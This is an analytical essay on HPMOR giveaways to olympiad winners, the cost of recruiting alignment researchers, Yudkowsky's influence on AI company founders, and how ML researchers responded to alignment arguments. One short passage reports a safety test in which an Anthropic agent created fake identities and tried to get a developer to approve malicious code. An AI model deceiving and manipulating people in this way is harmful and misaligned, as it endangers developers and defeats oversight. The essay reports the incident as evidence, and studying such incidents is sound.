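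His second question was whether olympiad contestants were the right readers. Habryka believed that the contests select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that contestants are young enough to change their plans, since most have not yet chosen a university. A commenter supported him by citing Agarwal and Gaule (2018), who found that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten American mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

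The third question was whether the team could carry out the plan, and Habryka called this the weakest link. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with the SPARC summer camp and with the team behind the Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who ran that printing, later wrote that the claim about the printing team was false and that he had been surprised to learn of the grant.

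The claim about top people is the most important part of the case, but it is hard to use because Habryka gave no number and was describing a circle of people who already admired HPMOR. They had found the story themselves or through friends, and had chosen to read its 660,000 words. Contestants would be given it with a medal, whether or not they wanted it, so a donor can't infer from the story's success with those readers how many contestants would get past chapter 10.

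### Objections and replies

The grant caused a long argument on the EA Forum. One critic thought it felt right to the grantmakers but lacked the evidence and careful analysis that effective altruists demand of everyone else. The critic argued that if the aim was to interest contestants in effective altruism, books such as Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* were more direct and much cheaper than $43 a set, and a link to Singer's TED talk was free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic thought mathematics olympiad contestants needed it less than almost anyone. The critic also expected that newcomers who saw the grant would lose faith in the whole movement.

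Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund what they think will work best, even when their reasons are hard to explain to outsiders, and then explain as much as they can. Yagudin said that the olympiads' organisers had read HPMOR, and that this was largely why he could give contestants anything. He had asked the organisers whether they would like the book as a prize if he found a sponsor, but had promised nothing. He had also avoided presenting himself as an effective altruist because he knew this could harm the movement's reputation.

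*Doing Good Better* was cheaper, but the contest's organisers would not have accepted it, so its price matters little here. Whittington, Low and Allis gave copies away in New Zealand, at an average cost of NZ$15 each including postage, to people who requested them on a website.

Others defended the aim of teaching reasoning. One commenter had known many Oxford students who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. Habryka had seen the same gap at SPARC events. He added that a few exceptional people produce most intellectual progress, so a small improvement in how they think could be worth a lot.

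Even supporters of the grant disliked the idea of recruiting school pupils. One wanted contestants to think independently about the long term, and would have been content if some concluded that effective altruism had major flaws. Habryka thought it would be wrong to try to persuade contestants to join. He preferred HPMOR partly because people would see the other books as attempts to recruit them, and he trusted the olympiads' organisers to protect minors.

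This answers the ethical complaint fairly well, but it weakens the case for the grant as a way of producing researchers. As evidence of HPMOR's effect, Habryka cited people who had entered his community through it. When critics asked whether it would bring contestants into the community, he said that membership mattered much less than helping them think. A count of later careers could not show whether the gift had helped them think.

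Several commenters thought that four heavy volumes would put people off, and that a booklet of the first 17 chapters, like the one they believed CFAR used at workshops, would get more people to continue the story online. Habryka had tried both and generally had less success with the booklets. He had lent his printed set to at least five people, perhaps one of whom would have read the story otherwise. Another commenter suggested trying both versions in case one was obviously better. Yagudin had no time to do this for Kyiv but promised to consider the advice for St Petersburg.

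The pandemic then prevented the St Petersburg gathering, and there seems to be no published account of how many contestants received a set or what they thought of it. Habryka had said he would wait to see how the grant turned out before recommending books for other competitions. The critic was right about the reputational damage, at least on a small scale. A forum devoted to mocking rationalists took notice of the grant, and a funder was still nervous about it five years later.

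### The Russian printing

Samin's project was much larger and used no money from effective altruism's funds. By his account, the campaign to print the Russian translation was the most heavily funded in the history of Russian crowdfunding. It paid for 21,000 three-volume sets, of which about 11,000 went to backers. Samin could spend the money only on printing and distribution, so he had thousands of sets left and no obvious use for them.

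In December 2022 he began sending copies of HPMOR to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, biology and other subjects. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, his appeal for ideas, describes the plan. Talented students would read the story, lend it to friends and pick up some of the values of effective altruism. Emails would then introduce them to 80,000 Hours and other material, and some would join the community and choose a cause. His evidence was that most Russian effective altruists he knew of had joined the community through HPMOR and then the Sequences. In the appeal he also hoped that media coverage would bring the story up to 30,000 online readers, in which case the printed copies would have accounted for the smaller part of the effect.

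A new law banned mentions of LGBT people in books, and Samin was not sure HPMOR would remain legal, so there was some pressure to move quickly.

Students had to request the book through a form. Samin's team advertised it with endorsements from well-known science communicators, literary critics and a coach of Moscow's mathematics team. Many also asked for one of two books that deal directly with threats to humanity, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. About 250 of the first 400 recipients requested Russell's book, so a majority were at least curious about AI. When a volunteer wanted to include finalists of the national cybersecurity olympiad who had not won, he set them a puzzle and sent books to those who solved it.

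By January 2025 about 1,500 current and former students had received a set, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Another 2,126 sets had gone to public libraries, and 6,000 were left. The original money had run out, and the team had spent about 2.2 million roubles (over $20,000) of its own on postage and the other two books. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, put the average cost of delivering a set at about $5.

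The second half of the plan had hardly begun. Samin had contact details for all 1,500 medallists, but neither he nor anyone else in the Russian-speaking community had time to use them. The only follow-up had been an email to some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship scheme for talented teenagers. A couple of them had become fellows. Samin asked for a Russian speaker who understood the danger from AI to go through the medallists one by one, send the promising ones a summary and offer them a call. He thought most researchers who fitted that description would spend their time better on this than on their research.

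One IMO medallist replied that they saw no value in giving the story to possible alignment researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience. Another had come into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and found the plan extremely reasonable. A third person thought that identifying high-value targets for a movement sounded like a cult tactic. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it. He also claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got there because of HPMOR, and mentioned an informatics gold medallist who had just contacted him and was working through the ARENA course.

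That medallist may be the kind of recruit Samin was looking for, but is one person in 1,500, and Samin did not say whether the medallist had received one of his copies. If his broader claim is true, HPMOR was the usual way into the subject for Russians, who had few university groups or courses to introduce them to it. Even so, a printed set sent to a prizewinner may not have the same effect as a story that someone finds online.

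On 1 May 2026 Samin published data on the recipients' opinions in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* Approval is to be expected, because these readers had asked for the book, usually after seeing it praised, and some had already read it. As with the LessWrong census, enthusiasts were also the most likely to answer.

### Bangalore

Aditya Arpitha Prasad, a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science, proposed giving away copies of HPMOR in India. In his Manifund proposal, *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, he asked for between $4,500 and $9,000 to print 300 to 600 copies at $15 each. He planned to give out about 70 per cent at events in leading universities, whose entrance exams had already selected for problem-solving. The rest would go to schools, where he would ask each class who the curious one was. When it was suggested that he offer prizes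 for reading the free online version, he replied that he already sent people links and that they seldom led to much reading.

Scott Alexander considered the proposal for his own grants programme. In a passage reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he wrote that someone had calculated handing out HPMOR to be a "super-cost-effective" way to grow the movement. He did not name this person or give the figures, so readers cannot check the assumptions. He turned the proposal down because people had been angry with him the last time someone spent charitable money on printing fan fiction, and he hated that. He suggested using an impact market instead, a site where investors crowdfund grant proposals, according to Scene Wiki's *impact market*. If someone later showed that the giveaway had worked, he could buy the investors' stake without looking crazy.

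Samin thought that giving printed books to more or less random people was probably not cost-effective, and that his own project had depended on friendly journalists, coaches and critics whom Prasad did not have. He also warned that J. K. Rowling now limited printings of fan fiction to 25 copies.

Prasad raised $1,000 in eight payments, the largest $500. His final report to Manifund lists 196 copies for $1,305. He gave out about half at talks on AI risk at two institutes in Delhi, and intended the other half, which were better printed, for an AI safety hackathon and an effective altruism conference. He had planned to ask recipients two months later whether they had read the book and wanted volume two, so each copy seems to have contained only the first part of the story.

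People were slower to fill in his form than he had expected, and few passed the book on or came to him for copies. A few readers loved it, but he concluded that the idea "does not scale easily" and was not worth more effort. He had done better at elite universities and at events for people who were already almost interested. This is discouraging for anybody hoping that a giveaway can reach new people, because those who were almost interested were already the most likely to find the subject without him.

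### The cost of a recruit

The cost of adding one researcher to the field is

cost per added researcher = cost per recipient / share of recipients who become researchers because of the gift.

The first number is known for all these projects and the second for none of them. The last three columns therefore use assumed shares.

| Giveaway | Recipients | Cost per recipient | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
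|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two olympiads, as planned in 2019 | 650 | $43 | $4,300 | $43,000 | $430,000 |
| Bangalore, as proposed | 300–600 | $15 | $1,500 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| India, as carried out | 196 | $6.66 | $670 | $6,700 | $67,000 |
| Russian olympiad winners, delivery only | About 1,500 | $5 | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The Russian figure is low because backers had already paid for the printing. The $43 was Yagudin's upper limit, and he later expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for Kyiv and less for St Petersburg.

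Whether these prices are good depends on what a researcher is worth. At the $150,000 that Open Philanthropy used as a rough guide for its 2020 survey, giving away $43 sets breaks even if about one recipient in 3,500 becomes a researcher because of it. Participants in one online discussion put the right price of a highly engaged effective altruist anywhere from $3,333 to $333,333, which would put the break-even rate anywhere from one in 77 to one in 7,700.

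So the gift could be worth the money even if it nearly always failed. At a rate of one in 3,500, there is a more than 80 per cent chance that none of the 650 contestants would enter the field because of the book. A donor who saw no result would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the gift was sensible. This makes a giveaway easy to defend, and it means that the case for one depends almost entirely on the assumed rate.

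People tend to estimate that rate generously. *The unreasonable effectiveness of gifting the 80000 Hours book* includes a guess, meant to be conservative, that half of the friends given a career guide will read it and a tenth of those readers will come to share the values of effective altruism. That is one in 20, but for a book much shorter than HPMOR and given by a friend. At that rate, the 2019 plan would produce 32 new effective altruists at about $860 each, though most effective altruists do not do AI safety research.

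Printing and postage costs also leave out the readers' time, which is worth more than the money spent. HPMOR takes 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Contestants who enjoy it lose nothing, but those who read it out of politeness give up the equivalent of a working week.

### From liking the story to working on AI

A recipient who enjoys HPMOR is still several steps from a career in AI alignment. Suppose half of Samin's 1,500 recipients finish the book, and a fifth of those 750 go on to read about the danger from AI. That leaves 150 people. If one in ten of them tries to enter the field, and one in five of those who try finds a job, there are three new researchers. If half would have entered the field anyway, the gift has added one or two people, or about one for every 1,000 copies.

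All of these proportions are invented, but a high rating for the story would help with only the first. Even if all 750 readers gave it full marks, the total would stay the same. The later steps depend on things the book does not supply, such as someone to talk to, a course and a salary. Samin's unused contact list matters because his theory relied on emails and introductions to lead people from the story to a cause, and the recipients got only the story.

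It is also too early to count how many recipients entered these careers. One who was 17 when the first parcels went out in December 2022 is about 21 now and may still be choosing a master's degree.

Samin could ask recipients what difference the book made. *I'll fund you to give away Doing Good Better* describes a plan to ask about 28 recipients of another giveaway what they had done that they would not have done otherwise, but the organiser worried that they might misunderstand the question or be unable to answer accurately. Olympiad winners would have the same difficulty, and those who had been offered free books and a phone call might also overstate the book's effect out of politeness.

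### A controlled test

A better method is to pick the recipients by lottery. Organisers would collect requests from eligible students who had not read HPMOR, send it to a random half and keep the names of both halves. Several years later they would look everyone up in public records, so that the results included people who would ignore a questionnaire. Some students in the other half would read the story free online, so the test would measure the effect of receiving a printed set, which is what the donor pays for, and would understate the effect of reading it.

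The trouble is the number of people required. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the share who enter the field without the gift and p₂ the share who enter with it. If 1 per cent would enter anyway and the book raised this to 1.1 per cent, which is one extra researcher per 1,000 copies, n is about 163,000. Two such groups would fill the 2019 giveaway 500 times over.

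The test would be practical if it measured an earlier and more common outcome, such as starting a course on AI safety. If 5 per cent of students would start one without the book and 10 per cent with it, about 430 people in each group would be enough, and Samin had 1,500. A third group could receive *Human Compatible* instead, to answer the 2019 critic's question about more direct books. Starting a course is still some way from a career, but it is much closer to one than a rating is.

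Samin could no longer run this test on people who already had the book, but he could still test the effect of following up with them. He could invite a random half of his list to a call about AI risk and compare what the two halves were doing a year later. Whoever ran either test would have to record what kind of AI work people took up, because a gold medallist who read HPMOR and went to build more powerful models would otherwise be counted as a success.

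## Readers who went on to build AI

Yudkowsky also helped bring people and money into capabilities work, which he now wants governments to halt. Founders of DeepMind and OpenAI have ties to him or to his ideas. He may have convinced some of them that very capable AI was possible, or that careful people had to build it before careless ones did. His introductions to wealthy people could also help a company, even if its founders had not read HPMOR.

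The journalist Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years, reviewed his 2025 book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She writes that many of the people he persuaded now study AI systems, design ways to monitor them or check how safely AI companies behave, while others decided that AI was going to be big and are building it. She doesn't estimate the size of either group.

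### Altman's statement

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do anything a human brain can. As quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

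Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that such machines would probably kill everyone, so *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) raised the possibility that Altman was trolling him. The two men were on good enough terms to pose for a selfie with the musician Grimes that month (TIME, 2023). Altman's claim could still be accurate, but if he was trolling, he had a reason to exaggerate.

Writers have repeated Altman's statement about Yudkowsky so often that it can look like several pieces of evidence. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025) and a profile in DT Next both cite it to show Yudkowsky's importance, but Altman is the only source for the part about OpenAI. He doesn't mention the Sequences or HPMOR, so the statement is about Yudkowsky's influence and only indirectly about his writings.

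### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investors.

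Sebastian Mallaby tells much the same story in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to *Book Review*'s summary, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel. The accounts differ on whether Legg was included, but agree that Yudkowsky made the introduction. They may not be fully independent, since Hassabis spoke to both the reporters and Mallaby, but Altman seems to have been right about this.

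*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) reports that Thiel had given Yudkowsky's institute some of its early funding, which is presumably how Yudkowsky came to know him. Neither account of the deal describes the Sequences or HPMOR as playing a part in it. The Sequences had ended the year before, and HPMOR was only a few months old.

It is hard to know how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14, and he planned to use Thiel's love of chess to get his attention. Someone that determined might have reached Thiel another way, but few investors would have listened to a plan for AGI in 2010. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late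 2012 he thought AI was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. An introduction from Yudkowsky probably mattered most in the short period before large companies became interested.

### Believing that AGI was possible

Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, is the best documented case of a founder who read about AI safety before building AI. Transformer's *Book Review*, another review of the 2025 book, calls the young Brockman an avid reader of Yudkowsky. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman started his own account with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which he said had inspired him when he was learning to program. Turing thought that nobody could write down all the rules for intelligent conversation, but that someone might build a machine that learned as a child does, from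 a teacher's rewards and punishments.

At Harvard, Brockman asked his professors about doing AI research and decided that their methods were too rigid to lead to such a machine. After 2012 he kept reading about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He asked someone he knew in the field for introductions, which led him back to some of his smartest friends from college.

By 2015 he was also thinking about how AI might go wrong. He remembers some online writings as "very cool thought experiments", and he ran a weekly reading group on the subject at Stripe, the payments company where he was chief technology officer. He concluded that the best use of his career would be to help AI "go slightly better than it would without me". He didn't name any of the writers, and his description fits both the Sequences and some of Bostrom's papers.

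By Brockman's account, Turing and the deep learning papers convinced him that AGI was possible. His online reading seems to have given him a further reason to care how people built it. He came to the job through an ordinary work connection. Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, sent him to Altman for advice, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay at Stripe.

The same history makes it hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students surprised other scientists with a neural network that could recognise common objects. Metz and colleagues report that Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu then bid for the three researchers in an auction, which Hinton stopped at $44 million. Large companies were by then paying for results, and would very likely have continued even if Yudkowsky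 had never written anything.

In his youth, Brockman competed internationally in chemistry and went to a national mathematics camp, and many of the people he looked up to there now work at OpenAI. This complicates the case for giving HPMOR to olympiad winners, because donors who hope to interest such teenagers in alignment are competing for them with the companies that build AI.

### Building it before someone else does

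DeepMind's founders believed that they were in a special position to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building AI despite its risks, since the aim was to limit its harms, not to stop or pause it. When the founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but refused these terms, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

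Founders who wanted to build powerful AI carefully were close to a position Yudkowsky had once held. His institute's original goal was to create a superhuman AI. Watkins describes a later period when Yudkowsky accepted that such a machine might be dangerous but still thought people could align it with human values. Piper traces the companies' ambitions to what Yudkowsky and others wrote about superhuman machines in the early 2000s, before the Sequences.

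DeepMind passed the same concern on to Elon Musk. About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference held by Thiel's fund. Musk later explained over lunch that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

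Google's purchase of DeepMind left Musk without a say in the lab. He also quarrelled with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, over whether machines would destroy humanity. In the summer of 2015 Musk dined with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI launched later that year. Brockman recalls on his blog that Musk and Altman came to an August dinner with a clear idea of a project to build safe AI for everyone's benefit. Neither Brockman nor Metz and colleagues name Yudkowsky among the guests.

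Yudkowsky could still have been indirectly critical to the decision, if his arguments were what first made the founders worry about AI. Only the founders could confirm that, and Altman is the one who has said so. But Piper thinks Altman seems to believe whatever is most compelling to the person he is talking to. By 2015 the founders could also have got that worry from *Superintelligence* or from Hassabis.

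Distrust among AI developers then led some of them to start new companies, and the race sped up each time. Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that OpenAI's founders set out to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. In a harsher 2025 account, reported by Windows Central, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and use the lead to work on safety, but that Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever feared Hassabis would become a dictator. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which TIME counted as at least the third company that insiders had started in the belief that they could build such AI more safely.

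A plan to build AGI carefully before anyone else does requires a lead over competitors. If every worried group trusts only itself, each new company leaves all of them less time to work on safety. A reader could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about the danger and still increase it by starting another company.

Mallaby doubts that the founders' behaviour needs a special explanation. He thinks people generally accept the risks of new technology because they want what it offers. Mounk mentioned Hinton's remark, made with J. Robert Oppenheimer in mind, that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist. If these explanations are right, some founders would have built AI anyway, and the argument about careful people gave them a good reason to do what they already wanted.

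### Anthropic and Emmett Shear

The evidence about Anthropic's founders ties them to a movement, effective altruism, more than to any text. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model, and had ties to the movement. He disliked the commercial direction of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, planning to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists wanted.

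Transformer calls Amodei an early acolyte of both the effective altruists and the rationalists. He probably knew Yudkowsky's arguments, then, but this doesn't show that the Sequences or HPMOR changed his plans. There is better evidence for some people who later worked at Anthropic, such as Neel Nanda, who has described his own path from HPMOR.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, read HPMOR as Yudkowsky released it in instalments, and read it again in 2022. He appears in the story as a Gryffindor Quidditch player who falls off a possibly faulty broomstick. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reports that Shear called the cameo a birthday gift. He also said that he accepted Yudkowsky's argument for doom, and put the chance of doom at between 5 and 50 per cent.

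In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and made Shear interim chief executive, but Altman returned within days. Shear's appointment shows that the board of a leading AI company could accept a devoted reader of HPMOR. However, he was there too briefly to build anything, and nobody has shown that HPMOR got him the job.

### Yudkowsky's own view

Yudkowsky saw the creation of OpenAI as a defeat. In a podcast interview in early 2023, he said that he had cried by himself late at night and thought, "We will not rise above." In remarks collected by Quotewise, he called the company "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". Its founders had worried that a secret elite would get hold of AI, so they wanted to open everything up. Yudkowsky thought they were worried about the wrong problem, because nobody knew how to build AI in the first place.

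In those remarks, Yudkowsky blames other people's response to the danger and doesn't discuss whether his own warnings attracted them to it. Transformer discusses that possibility, describing the warnings as intoxicating as well as alarming and Yudkowsky as a figure out of Greek tragedy.

Yudkowsky's opinion of his other recruits has fallen too. In April 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at zero, and he has since spent much of his time telling people not to build advanced AI. According to Piper, he has a low opinion of the converts who build AI and thinks most of those trying to make it safe are pursuing an impossible goal. In his view, then, recruiting more people into alignment research did little good, even when it worked as he had intended.

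### Counting people at AI companies

Most observers who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI would say his influence did harm if it led someone to train more powerful models. They disagree about readers who do safety research at AI companies, such as Alex Turner at Google DeepMind.

One objection to such jobs is that safety work makes a company's products easier to sell and its plans easier to defend. Some people in the community also suspect that Altman hired well-known safety researchers partly to disarm critics, who might otherwise have made building AGI as disreputable as working for a tobacco company. That is conjecture about his motives, but a company could benefit this way even if nobody planned it.

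One argument for taking jobs at AI companies is that people less concerned with safety might otherwise build AI. One commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies that cared only about profit, and considered DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. Researchers inside a company can also study its newest models and argue for delays or tests. Brockman says that humans must keep control of AI forever, and that much of the computing power behind Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, went into safety and alignment. He was promoting a product at the time, but leaders who had never thought about the problem might not have mentioned it.

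Recent events support both sides. Anthropic says its model Claude is already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that, during an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code, though no harm is known to have resulted. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to be more careful, and their company still built a system that could do this. But the behaviour came to light because someone was testing for it.

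The other founders are just as ambitious. Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word once in the name of Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis is giving up the daily running of DeepMind to focus on the future of AGI as chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A simple formula shows how far the total depends on the view one takes of safety staff:

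net recruits = S + w × C − B

S is the number of readers doing safety research outside the companies, C the number doing it inside them, and B the number building more capable AI. The weight w is the value of a safety researcher at a company relative to one outside. In an invented example, 100 readers enter the field, of whom 30 do safety work outside the companies, 40 do it inside and 30 build more capable AI.

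| View of safety staff at AI companies | w | Net recruits |
|---|---|---|
| As useful as safety researchers elsewhere | 1 | 40 |
| Some use, but they also help the company | 0.5 | 20 |
| Help and harm cancel out | 0 | 0 |
| As harmful as people who build AI | −1 | −40 |

The same 100 careers can look like a success or a disaster, and better surveys of who read what would not settle which it is. The formula also gives everyone in a group equal weight, which is plainly wrong for founders. Hassabis counts as one person in B, but he started a company that hired many others.

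Time is a better measure for someone like Yudkowsky. If his influence on founders and investors brought AGI forward by a year, a safety field of 600 people, roughly its size in 2025, lost 600 researcher-years of preparation. To make up for that, he would need to have recruited 60 extra safety researchers who each work for ten years, or five if he brought AGI forward by only a month.

This assumes that a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. People who favour working at AI companies would say that researchers learn much more once they have powerful systems to study, so some of the lost years would have achieved little. Yudkowsky would probably object that if most alignment research is hopeless, extra researchers can't make up for an earlier AGI, however many his writings brought in.

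## What established ML researchers made of the writings, and who was put off

Established machine learning researchers run laboratories, supervise doctoral students and review each other's papers, so losing their goodwill could have done alignment research more harm than the loss of a few recruits. People who think Yudkowsky lost that goodwill usually claim that researchers disliked him and his style, that the dislike made them reject the alignment problem, and that a more respectable messenger would have won them over. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a professor can find Yudkowsky insufferable and still worry about AI, or dismiss the worry on technical grounds without ever having heard of him.

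### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, who had come to AI safety through CHAI, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers the year before to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off (Gates 2023, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*).

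About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, so most had probably not read enough of Yudkowsky to be put off by him. After Gates explained the first argument, 55 people called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of them had never heard of alignment. Researchers who already knew the term were a little more likely to accept the argument than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their earlier sources had put them off the subject.

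Researchers who rejected the arguments mostly gave reasons about the technology. Some thought that engineers would solve alignment as a normal part of building AI, or would catch problems in testing. Others said that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that humans are badly aligned too. None of the common reasons concerned the people making the arguments. But few people would tell a friendly interviewer that they dismissed an idea because of its author, and none of the main questions was about Yudkowsky. Researchers who found the subject irritating may also have ignored the invitation. Usually fewer than one in 20 accepted, although Gates offered to pay them.

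Gates found that people who accepted both arguments had a higher h-index on average than those who rejected at least one, and tended to come from higher-ranked universities. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. These results don't fit the idea that eminent scientists look down on an amateur, but 38 of the 97 researchers were doctoral students and only 15 were professors of any rank, so Gates learned little about the most senior people.

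Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he writes that more senior academics were more likely to dismiss the problem quickly, though he had talked to only a handful of professors. He suggests this was because their status depended on their existing field, they outranked him, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. None of these reasons depends on an opinion of Yudkowsky. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also reports that, in a 2022 survey of conference authors, researchers with five years' experience or less saw more risk than their seniors.

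Hobbhahn's advice on what to send people is more directly relevant to the Sequences. He found that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed. When he began with human extinction, people were more likely to think that he wanted attention or wasn't doing serious research, so he learned to begin with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network does what it does. Judged by these preferences, the several hundred blog posts of the Sequences and a Harry Potter story were a very poor introduction for such researchers.

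### Eight introductions to the problem

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tested some introductions on researchers directly. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), they describe asking about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences to read or watch the same eight pieces. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

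| Place | Author | Piece | Author's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | "More is Different for AI" | Machine learning |
| 2 | Vael Gates | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | Cognitive science |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Language processing |
| 4 | John Schulman | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Machine learning |
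| 5 | Stuart Russell | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Alignment |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Grant-making |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Philosophy |

None of the pieces is by Yudkowsky. Schulman's probably appeared first on LessWrong, but he was a well-known researcher at OpenAI, and the participants could see the authors' names. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The bottom two pieces were popular among effective altruists, so people who chose introductions by their own taste were likely to choose badly for this audience.

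This is fairly good evidence that the style of the Sequences would not have suited these researchers, but weaker evidence that it mattered who was writing. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and several people who discussed the results suspected that researchers liked them because there was little in them to dispute. Gates did well without being an AI researcher, which suggests that status in the field was not the whole explanation. The scores near the top were also close. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

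One reader of Gates and Burns's post on LessWrong suggested showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates replied that there was unlikely to be the time or money for it, but that status clearly mattered, judging by the comments and much anecdotal evidence. The test would not need to be large. The published figures imply that individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point effect of the name, each version of the text would need about

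n = 15.7 × 1.1² / 0.5² ≈ 76 readers.

About 150 researchers would be enough for an experiment that presents the same text under two different authors' names. That is roughly 50% more than Gates interviewed. If one of the names were Yudkowsky's, the experiment would be the first to directly measure his standing among researchers.

### How much of Yudkowsky's work researchers know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came close to measuring how far Yudkowsky's technical ideas had spread. Severin Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew several terms, including coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

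| Term | Had never heard of it, or knew only the name |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more able than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Markov random fields (a machine learning method) | 41% |

Only 8 per cent of Field's respondents knew the term "coherent extrapolated volition" well or fairly well. This figure probably overstates familiarity among researchers at large, since about one in ten respondents worked on AI safety and Field recruited most of those through a safety fellowship. But the term is old and specialised, and someone could have read all of HPMOR without meeting it. Two fifths of respondents hardly knew Markov random fields either, so not knowing a term doesn't necessarily mean contempt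 for the people who use it.

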